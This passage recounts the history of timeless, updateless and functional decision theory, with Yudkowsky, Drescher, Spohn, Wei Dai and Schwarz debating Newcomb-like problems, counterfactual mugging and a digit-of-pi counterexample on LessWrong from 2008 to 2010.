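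Among people who have received the demand, those who pay do far better. FDT agents can do better only if you also count the people who never received a demand because they would have refused. Schwarz accepts that an engineer choosing a rule for a machine's whole lifetime should count them. But he thinks a better test of a decision theory is how well it does across a wide range of problems, however the agent got into them, and he expects selfish CDT agents to win on that test. He adds that he cannot prove his test is better.

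The blackmail case depends on its numbers more than Schwarz's account suggests. Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and that everyone who would pay gets a demand. People who would refuse then do better on average only if blackmailers mistakenly approach fewer than one in a million of them. If blackmailers make that mistake more often, FDT also recommends paying. So FDT recommends refusing, the advice Schwarz calls insane, only when people who would refuse are almost never blackmailed.

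Another of Schwarz's cases lacks this feature. A man knows that having children would make his life miserable, though he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, the man would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having children. A causal theorist in his place stays childless and is happier. The commenter who defended FDT replied that its followers are more likely to have been born, and counted the case in its favour. Schwarz answered that he could not see how they do better, even statistically. The commenter was treating never being born as a loss to someone, which is a strange way to judge a decision theory.

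The same commenter argued that if predictors are perfect, every case in which FDT does worse is impossible, except those in which someone punishes agents for their theory. For example, no CDT agent ever sees the million. Schwarz replied that he had meant his predictors to be fallible. In 2020 another reader passed on an argument by the LessWrong user dxu that a person facing blackmail might be only the hypothetical person whose reaction the blackmailer is considering. This resembles Aaronson's suggestion that you might be the simulation. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was the real version of himself and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical.

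He also suggested that a CDT agent could get the benefits of cooperating and of resisting blackmail if it had different desires. A prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own will stay silent, and a man proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will not pay a blackmailer. Schwarz would build an agent for the real world this way. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's Problem, but that situation almost never comes up.

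Yudkowsky had ruled out this kind of move in an agent's own reasoning. In the 2008 post he wrote that "the utility function is not up for grabs", and that you should not rescue a theory by changing what you want, for example by deciding to prefer $1,000 to $1,000,000. In September 2008 he applied this idea to cooperation in "The True Prisoner's Dilemma". He thought that the usual story about two prisoners misleads people because they sympathise with the other prisoner, so the payoffs they feel differ from those in the table. In his version, the other player is an AI that wants only paperclips, and the stakes are billions of human lives on one side and a few paperclips on the other. Hardly anyone cares whether the AI gets its paperclips, so sympathy gives you no reason to cooperate. You would still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but a theory that recommends cooperating has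 to justify that without changing your preferences.

### The shelved theory, Drescher and Spohn

Yudkowsky was aware of the objection that verbal arguments for one-boxing are easy to find, and that the hard part is developing coherent mathematics that one-boxes without giving absurd results elsewhere. In January 2008 he wrote that he had worked out such a theory but shelved it because the write-up had started to turn into a small book. He said he would return to it if someone would accept it as a PhD thesis. He gave no details, so readers cannot check how closely the theory matched what he later called TDT.

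Yudkowsky did not mention Drescher in the post. He referred readers to Joyce, to a doctoral thesis on the standard positions and to the anthology *Paradoxes of Rationality and Cooperation*. In August 2009, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he named the debates over Newcomb's Problem and Pearl's work on causality as the two main things to study as background.

Yudkowsky seems to have read *Good and Real* only after he had announced his theory. He finished his posts on free will, which date from the middle of 2008, before reading it. The evidence for this order of events is mostly his own account. He called the book "practically Less Wrong in book form", but wrote that Drescher "doesn't seem to have invented quite the same decision theory I have". Other readers also noticed the overlap, and one wondered whether Drescher should sue them all for plagiarism, or the other way round.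 When Drescher began posting on LessWrong in 2009, he was pleased to find people working on similar problems "from a compatible vantage point", which suggests he saw their work as a parallel effort. Yudkowsky credited Drescher in print, citing the book in a footnote to the 2010 paper and in its list of references.

That list does not include Wolfgang Spohn, a German philosopher who had published something closer to TDT in 2003. A September 2012 LessWrong post, *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia*, credits Spohn with discovering TDT's algorithm first and says Yudkowsky presumably had not come across his work. Both men describe Newcomb's Problem with a Pearl-style causal graph and add a node for the agent's decision process, which Spohn calls an intention node and Yudkowsky a logical node. They then intervene on that node, cutting or screening off whatever lies upstream, and choose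 the value with the highest expected utility. If the prediction lies downstream of the node, it changes along with the act, so one-boxing has the higher expected utility.

In his 2012 paper *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn argues that causal decision theorists should take one box once they use "reflexive" models, which represent how an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause its actions. He considered this position consistent with CDT.

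Wei Dai, commenting on the LessWrong post, agreed that the two theories look very similar. But he thought that Spohn had tried and failed in 2003 to give a good argument for cooperating in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. According to Dai, Spohn lacked the ideas that a decision is the running of an algorithm and that separate runs of the same algorithm are logically correlated. The two prisoners' intentions have no causal arrow between them, so intervening on one does not change the other. If both prisoners run the same algorithm, a single node can represent its output for both, and intervening on that node changes both moves.

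## 2009 to early 2010: timeless decision theory is set out and tested on LessWrong

Yudkowsky did not publish his theory for another year and a half. Meanwhile, contributors to LessWrong discussed it by name, as timeless decision theory (TDT), and in August 2009 one reader asked how anyone could make sense of references to unpublished material. By then, other people's puzzles and proposals had begun to prompt Yudkowsky to explain the theory.

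In March 2009, Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor, posted a puzzle called "Counterfactual Mugging". The Predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and the Predictor asks you for the $100. Paying now gains you nothing, yet people who would pay do better on average than people who would not.

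In July, Yudkowsky posted "Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve", about difficulties in a theory he had not yet explained. In August, Dai wrote that there seemed to be "little hope" of seeing the theory soon, and offered his own in "Towards a New Decision Theory". Dai's theory later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT).

Dai pictured the agent as a program that takes all its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. The world is a larger program that calls the agent's program at one or more points. The agent works out how the world program would run for each output it could return, and it returns the output that leads to the run it prefers most. If it is unsure which program describes the world, it weighs the candidates by fixed probabilities, which do not change when it receives an input.

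Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as such a program, in which the agent starts with $100. If the Predictor is never wrong, an agent that would pay ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that would refuse keeps its $100 either way. The calculation is the same after the coin has landed heads, so the agent pays. If the Predictor can be wrong, paying is still better if doing so raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

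An updateless agent can still learn from evidence. In another of Dai's examples, the agent draws balls from an urn of five red and five white balls, and before each draw it states the probability that the ball will be red. It gets the best average score by giving the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is the same answer it would reach by ordinary updating. But an agent usually cannot prove what would follow from each of its outputs, and Dai left a large gap here by assuming that it had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplied reasonable guesses.

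### Two calculators

When Dai learned that Yudkowsky's theory also relied on uncertainty about mathematical facts, he asked why Yudkowsky had not mentioned it earlier and saved people from guessing. Yudkowsky replied on 19 August with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which he described as a list of starting ideas from which a reader with enough background could recreate the theory. His one-sentence summary was to choose "as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement", including its output wherever else that computation runs.

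The argument begins with two envelopes that contain copies of the same letter, one bound for Mars and the other for Venus. If you open one, you learn what is in the other, because the letter is a common cause of both. But if you read the letter before it left, you learn nothing new about one envelope by opening the other. The general rule in causal graphs is that if neither of two events affects the other, and you know all their common causes and have seen none of their common effects, any uncertainty you still have about one must be independent of your uncertainty about the other.

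Now you send two calculators instead, both set to compute 123 × 456. You inspect every part of them before launch, so you know all their physical common causes. You have not done the multiplication, so you do not know what either will display. When the one on Mars shows 56,088, you conclude that the one on Venus does too. Your uncertainties were therefore correlated, which the rule forbids if the graph contains only physical events.

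Yudkowsky solved this by adding a node for the result of 123 × 456, with an arrow to each display. Such a logical node stands for the still unknown result of a known computation. It also behaves like a cause in other ways. If two of three slightly unreliable calculators showed 56,088 and the third showed 56,086, you would conclude that the correct product was probably 56,088 and that the third calculator had made an error.

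The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's Problem. Suppose you have read your own source code and know that the Predictor will simulate a copy of it, but you have not yet decided what to do. Your choice is still correlated with the contents of the box, although neither causes the other and you have already examined their physical common causes. Yudkowsky inferred that the remaining common cause must be the unknown output of your decision computation. He invited readers to find another causal graph that fit the same facts.

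This is a good argument for putting a logical node in the graph, but a causal theorist could accept the node and still take both boxes. Intervening on the physical act would cut the arrow from the logical node to the act and leave the prediction unchanged. TDT also requires the claim that an agent should intervene on the logical node.

### The formula

Yudkowsky's formula makes that claim explicit. In slightly tidier notation, the agent picks the action *A* with the highest value of

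Σ *U*(*O*) × *P*(this computation yields *A* □→ *O* | rest of universe)

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes *O*.

- *U*(*O*) is how much the agent values the outcome.
- The arrow □→ marks a counterfactual: if this computation were to yield *A*, then *O* would result. The agent evaluates it by setting the logical node to *A* and cutting the node's links to its own causes.
- "Rest of universe" covers the agent's other knowledge, including the initial state of its own computation.
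- "This computation" is the evaluation of this very formula. Yudkowsky compared the self-reference to the device that Kurt Gödel used in his incompleteness theorems. The agent avoids an endless regress because it assumes an output at this point and does not try to calculate it.

CDT uses a formula of the same shape, with the physical act in place of the computation's output.

In Newcomb's Problem, the logical node has arrows to your act and to the Predictor's simulation, which determines what goes in the box. If the simulation is perfect, setting the node to "one box" means the box is full and you get $1,000,000, while setting it to "both boxes" means it is empty and you get $1,000. If the simulation errs one time in a hundred, the expected payoffs are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both.

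EDT gives the same figures, but the two theories differ on the smoking lesion. A TDT agent's desire to smoke is part of the initial state of its computation, so the agent already has the evidence of Eells's "tickle", as Yudkowsky acknowledged. The lesion is upstream of the output, so intervening on the output does not change the probability of the lesion, and the agent smokes. Eells had to give up one-boxing to use this defence, but TDT still one-boxes because the prediction is downstream of the output and changes with it. Yudkowsky's formulation does not cover agents that cannot observe their own desires.

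CDT also recommends smoking, but Yudkowsky thought its calculation was faulty. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, another post from August 2009, he pointed out that CDT assigns the smoker the average person's chance of having the lesion, although people who choose to smoke have a higher one. The same error loses money in Newcomb's Problem, because a two-boxer calculates as if the million had an average chance of being in the box, when it is almost certainly not there.

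In that post he also worked through Parfit's Hitchhiker, a puzzle named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying of thirst in the desert, and a driver who is good at reading people will take you to the city only if he expects you to pay him $100 when you arrive. If you are selfish and follow CDT or EDT, you will see no reason to pay once you are safe, so the driver leaves you behind. Under TDT, the rescue depends on the output of your computation, and you recompute whether it happens even though you know it has. If your computation had yielded "refuse", you would still be in the desert, so you pay. Drescher had reached the same kind of answer in the transparent-boxes problem, and TDT now provided a way to derive it from a graph.

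Counterfactual mugging is different because nothing you decide affects the coin. A TDT agent that has seen heads takes heads as given and keeps its $100. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of TDT's open problems with their updateless theory. He still claimed that TDT, with a correctly drawn graph, gave the right answer to 95 per cent of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature. He had no general method for drawing the graph when some computations depend on others or involve reasoning about them without simulating them exactly.

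### Three places to intervene

On 6 September, Anna Salamon compared Yudkowsky's TDT with two alternatives in the LessWrong post *Decision theory*. All three kinds of agent use Pearl's method, but each intervenes on a different node. One alternative to the TDT agent intervenes on its physical act, as CDT recommends, and the other intervenes on the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions.

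| Node the agent sets | Newcomb's Problem | One-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against a similar agent that cannot examine it |
|---|---|---|
| Its physical act | Two boxes | Defect |
| Its physical make-up | One box | Defect |
| Its algorithm's output | One box | Cooperate |

An agent that chooses its own make-up takes one box because the Predictor scans its brain, so a one-boxing brain causes the box to be full. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this agent cooperates only if its make-up physically causes the other player to cooperate. Spohn's intention node has the same limit. The third kind of agent can cooperate without a physical link, but only if it thinks the other player's move is likely enough to come from the same algorithm.

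Deciding when two agents run the same algorithm is difficult. One commenter, apparently Nesov, saw no need for an abstract computation that exists apart from the things that carry it out. He argued that two plants can be alike without being instances of some ideal plant, and that one should likewise relate the processes in two heads directly to each other. He also noted that it can be impossible to find out whether two programs always give the same results, so a theory that merges them into one node may obscure how anyone is supposed to recognise that they match.

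Another commenter doubted that the argument for cooperation would often apply between people. The commenter argued that people who have studied the Prisoner's Dilemma at university have mostly learned to defect, while people who cooperate by instinct are following a rule about honour. Neither group uses anything like TDT, so a TDT agent might well defect against both.

### A game that rewards the causal program

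Yudkowsky had claimed that TDT is reflectively consistent, so an agent following it would not choose to replace it. A commenter on *Ingredients* soon offered a counterexample, a game in which an organiser has built two programs that run TDT and cannot modify themselves, and you submit a third. Each program can read the others' code. The organiser then picks two of the three to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, without telling them which program they face. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0.

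Suppose you submit a program that runs CDT. Each TDT program has an even chance of facing the other TDT program, which will make the same choice, or yours, which will defect. Its expected payoff is 5/2 + 0/2 = 2.5 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. Your program gets 6 by defecting. If you submit a TDT program instead, everyone cooperates and yours gets 5. You therefore do better by submitting CDT, whichever theory you follow yourself. If you had to play in person, you would do better by first turning yourself into an agent that defects.

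Yudkowsky replied that the game was outside the class of problems he had in mind, which he later called decision-determined. In the game, the other programs respond to how your decision depends on theirs, so two algorithms that make the same move can face different payoffs. He had already listed this kind of interaction as an open problem. His reply preserves the claim of consistency but narrows it considerably, since one would expect such interactions between intelligent opponents who can read each other's code.

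He also questioned the set-up. If submitting CDT is always the sensible choice, it is odd that the other two programs run TDT. They might also adopt a policy of defecting whenever someone submits a CDT program, which would remove the reason to submit one. But then it matters whose policy comes first, and Yudkowsky had no theory of who moves first when agents reason about each other in this way. He thought that a player whose reasoning matches that of very few others might sometimes get away with defecting, because its choice would be weak evidence of what its opponents do. But a player could not leave a larger group of similar reasoners by randomizing its decisions, since the others would have the same reason to do so.

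### Drescher's metacircular theory

Drescher responded to the *Ingredients* post by proposing metacircular decision theory. It starts from an agent that considers each available action, infers what would be true if it took that action, and picks the action with the best result. Drescher showed that such an agent can derive a contradiction. Suppose action A1 is worth 1, A2 is worth 2, and so on, and the agent has found that A7 is worth 7. It then assumes that it chooses A6. Since it knows that it always picks the best action, it infers that A6 must be worth at least 7, but A6 is worth 6.

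The agent must therefore ignore something it knows when it considers an action it will not take. Drescher proposed that it choose what to ignore by the same method. It would compare sets of facts to ignore, adopt the set that led to the best outcome, and repeat this until the choice stopped changing.

Yudkowsky replied that TDT already settles what to ignore. When a TDT agent supposes that its computation yields A6, it cuts the link between that output and the comparison of values that would normally produce it, and recomputes only what depends on the output. The agent therefore cannot infer that A6 was the best option, so the contradiction does not arise.

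He also objected that the metacircular method requires an agent to have some prior view of what leads to what, because the agent must judge which set of facts leads to the best outcome. An agent that begins with CDT will adopt TDT only where its new code can still have a physical effect, as a self-modifying causal agent would. Applying the method again changes nothing, so the agent stops there. Agents that begin with other theories may settle on different ones. Yudkowsky therefore considered the method a test for decision theories and not yet a theory in itself.

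Drescher accepted much of this. He called his proposal "hastily specified and too simpleminded to be correct" and found TDT more promising than any other decision theory he knew of, including his own past and pending efforts. He then restated TDT in terms closer to those of his book. You can think of yourself as a particular physical agent and ask what would be true "if-timelessly" you performed some act. What would be true is whatever is causally downstream of your computation's output, everywhere that something approximately carries out that computation. This was a candidate definition for the relation between acts and outcomes that Drescher had relied on in *Good and Real* but could not define.

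He saw a practical advantage in stating the theory as one kind of counterfactual among several, because people could then ask which kind they ought to use. People think about the consequences of their acts, and they would need a reason to adopt TDT even after the Predictor has taken its snapshot of them.

### A digit of pi

The new definition requires knowing which computations depend on yours. When Drescher asked about this, Yudkowsky answered that another computation depends on yours if supposing that yours has a certain output lets you infer something new about the other's output. In February 2010, Drescher published a counterexample in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*.

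In his variant of the transparent-boxes problem, the Predictor infallibly works out whether you would take one box on seeing the million. It also picks a digit of pi so far along the decimal expansion that you can only assign a probability of 0.1 to its being zero. It fills the large box if either you would take one box or the digit is zero, but not both (an "exclusive or").

| What you would do on seeing the million | Digit is zero (probability 0.1) | Digit is not zero (probability 0.9) |
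|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Large box empty | Large box full |
| Take both boxes | Large box full | Large box empty |

You look and see the million. If you take one box, you can infer that the digit is not zero, and if you take both, you can infer that it is zero. Since you can infer something about the digit from each possible output of your computation, the digit depends on your choice by Yudkowsky's definition. A TDT agent therefore treats the digit as something its choice controls, even though nobody has any choice about a digit of pi. If the agent cares enough about the digit being zero, it takes both boxes to make it zero.

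Dai calculated what is at stake, valuing a zero at a billion dollars and assuming that everyone takes both boxes on finding the large one empty:

- Would take one box: 0.1 × 1,000,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 100,900,100
- Would take both: 0.1 × 1,001,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 100,101,000

The wish for a zero adds 100 million to each line, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Being someone who takes one box is better by $799,100.

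One reader objected that everyone who sees the million and takes both boxes gets the money and a zero as well, so there seemed to be no reason not to do the same. Drescher answered that if you were to take both, the large box would probably have been empty, even though you can see that it is full. He had used this argument for the original transparent-boxes problem, and someone who rejected it there has no new reason to accept it here. But supporters of TDT accept it there, so they cannot easily defend what the theory recommends about the digit.

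Yudkowsky agreed that this part of the theory was unfinished and suggested two repairs. One was to work out which mathematical facts make other mathematical facts true, so that a graph of mathematics would have directed arrows like a causal graph. The other, which he preferred, was to separate what you learn by mathematical reasoning from what you learn by looking. Seeing the money is your only reason to believe that exactly one of the two statements is true. The graph should therefore have arrows to the full box from both the prediction and the digit. When you then suppose a different choice, the contents of the box change but the digit does not.

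Drescher doubted that anyone could make this distinction. If a computer proves a theorem and you read the result on its screen, you have presumably learned it by mathematics, even though you had to look at the screen. The Predictor could likewise calculate from the laws of physics that the box will be full and tell you so while your eyes are shut. Drescher also thought the repair was circular, because it used arrows to define dependence, but placing the arrows already required a definition of dependence.

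Yudkowsky then proposed a more specific rule that once your decision computation has finished running somewhere and affected something physical, anything you learn from that effect belongs in the causal part of the graph. He admitted that the rule looked ad hoc but found that it also solved a different problem. In that problem, the Predictor tells you that you and Agent X make the same choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but Agent X is a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. The Predictor learned of the match by checking both choices, so under the rule you do not control what is on the paper. Without a rule like this, he wrote, your decision would be linked to "the price of fish" through exclusive or.

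A commenter proposed the simpler rule of never inferring one mathematical fact from another through a physical observation. Someone replied with a game in which this rule costs money. You pick a number from 0 to 2, and a hidden computation also produces a number from 0 to 2. You win $100, $10 or $1, depending on the sum of the two. A display shows the hidden number minus the Predictor's forecast of your pick, wrapped around to stay between 0 and 2. An agent that may infer the hidden number from the display can win $100 every time by picking one more than the display shows, or 0 if it shows 2. An agent that follows the rule has to guess, and wins $37 on average.

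Dai's updateless theory gives the right answer about the digit without any such rule. The agent chooses its response to seeing the million before taking into account that it has seen it, and at that stage its choice gives it no information about pi. Drescher found this elegant, but he suspected that it had moved the difficulty into writing the world program. Dai's program used the same function for the agent and for the Predictor's model of it, but the model could also be written as a separate function that happens to match the agent. The two versions describe the same actual events but differ on what would happen if the agent chose differently, and an agent using the second would take both boxes. Dai replied that a real AI would consider all possible world programs and use its memories and observations to work out which of them it was in. But no observation could help the agent choose between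 two programs that describe the same actual events.

Schwarz noted in 2018 that when Yudkowsky and Soares published functional decision theory, they still did not explain how to work out what would follow if a computation gave an output that it cannot give, and that they listed this as their main open question. He wondered why an agent should not instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that makes a certain choice, since this involves no mathematical falsehood. But in Drescher's example, an agent that sees the million and supposes that it is a two-boxer must still decide whether the box would then have been empty or the digit would have been zero.
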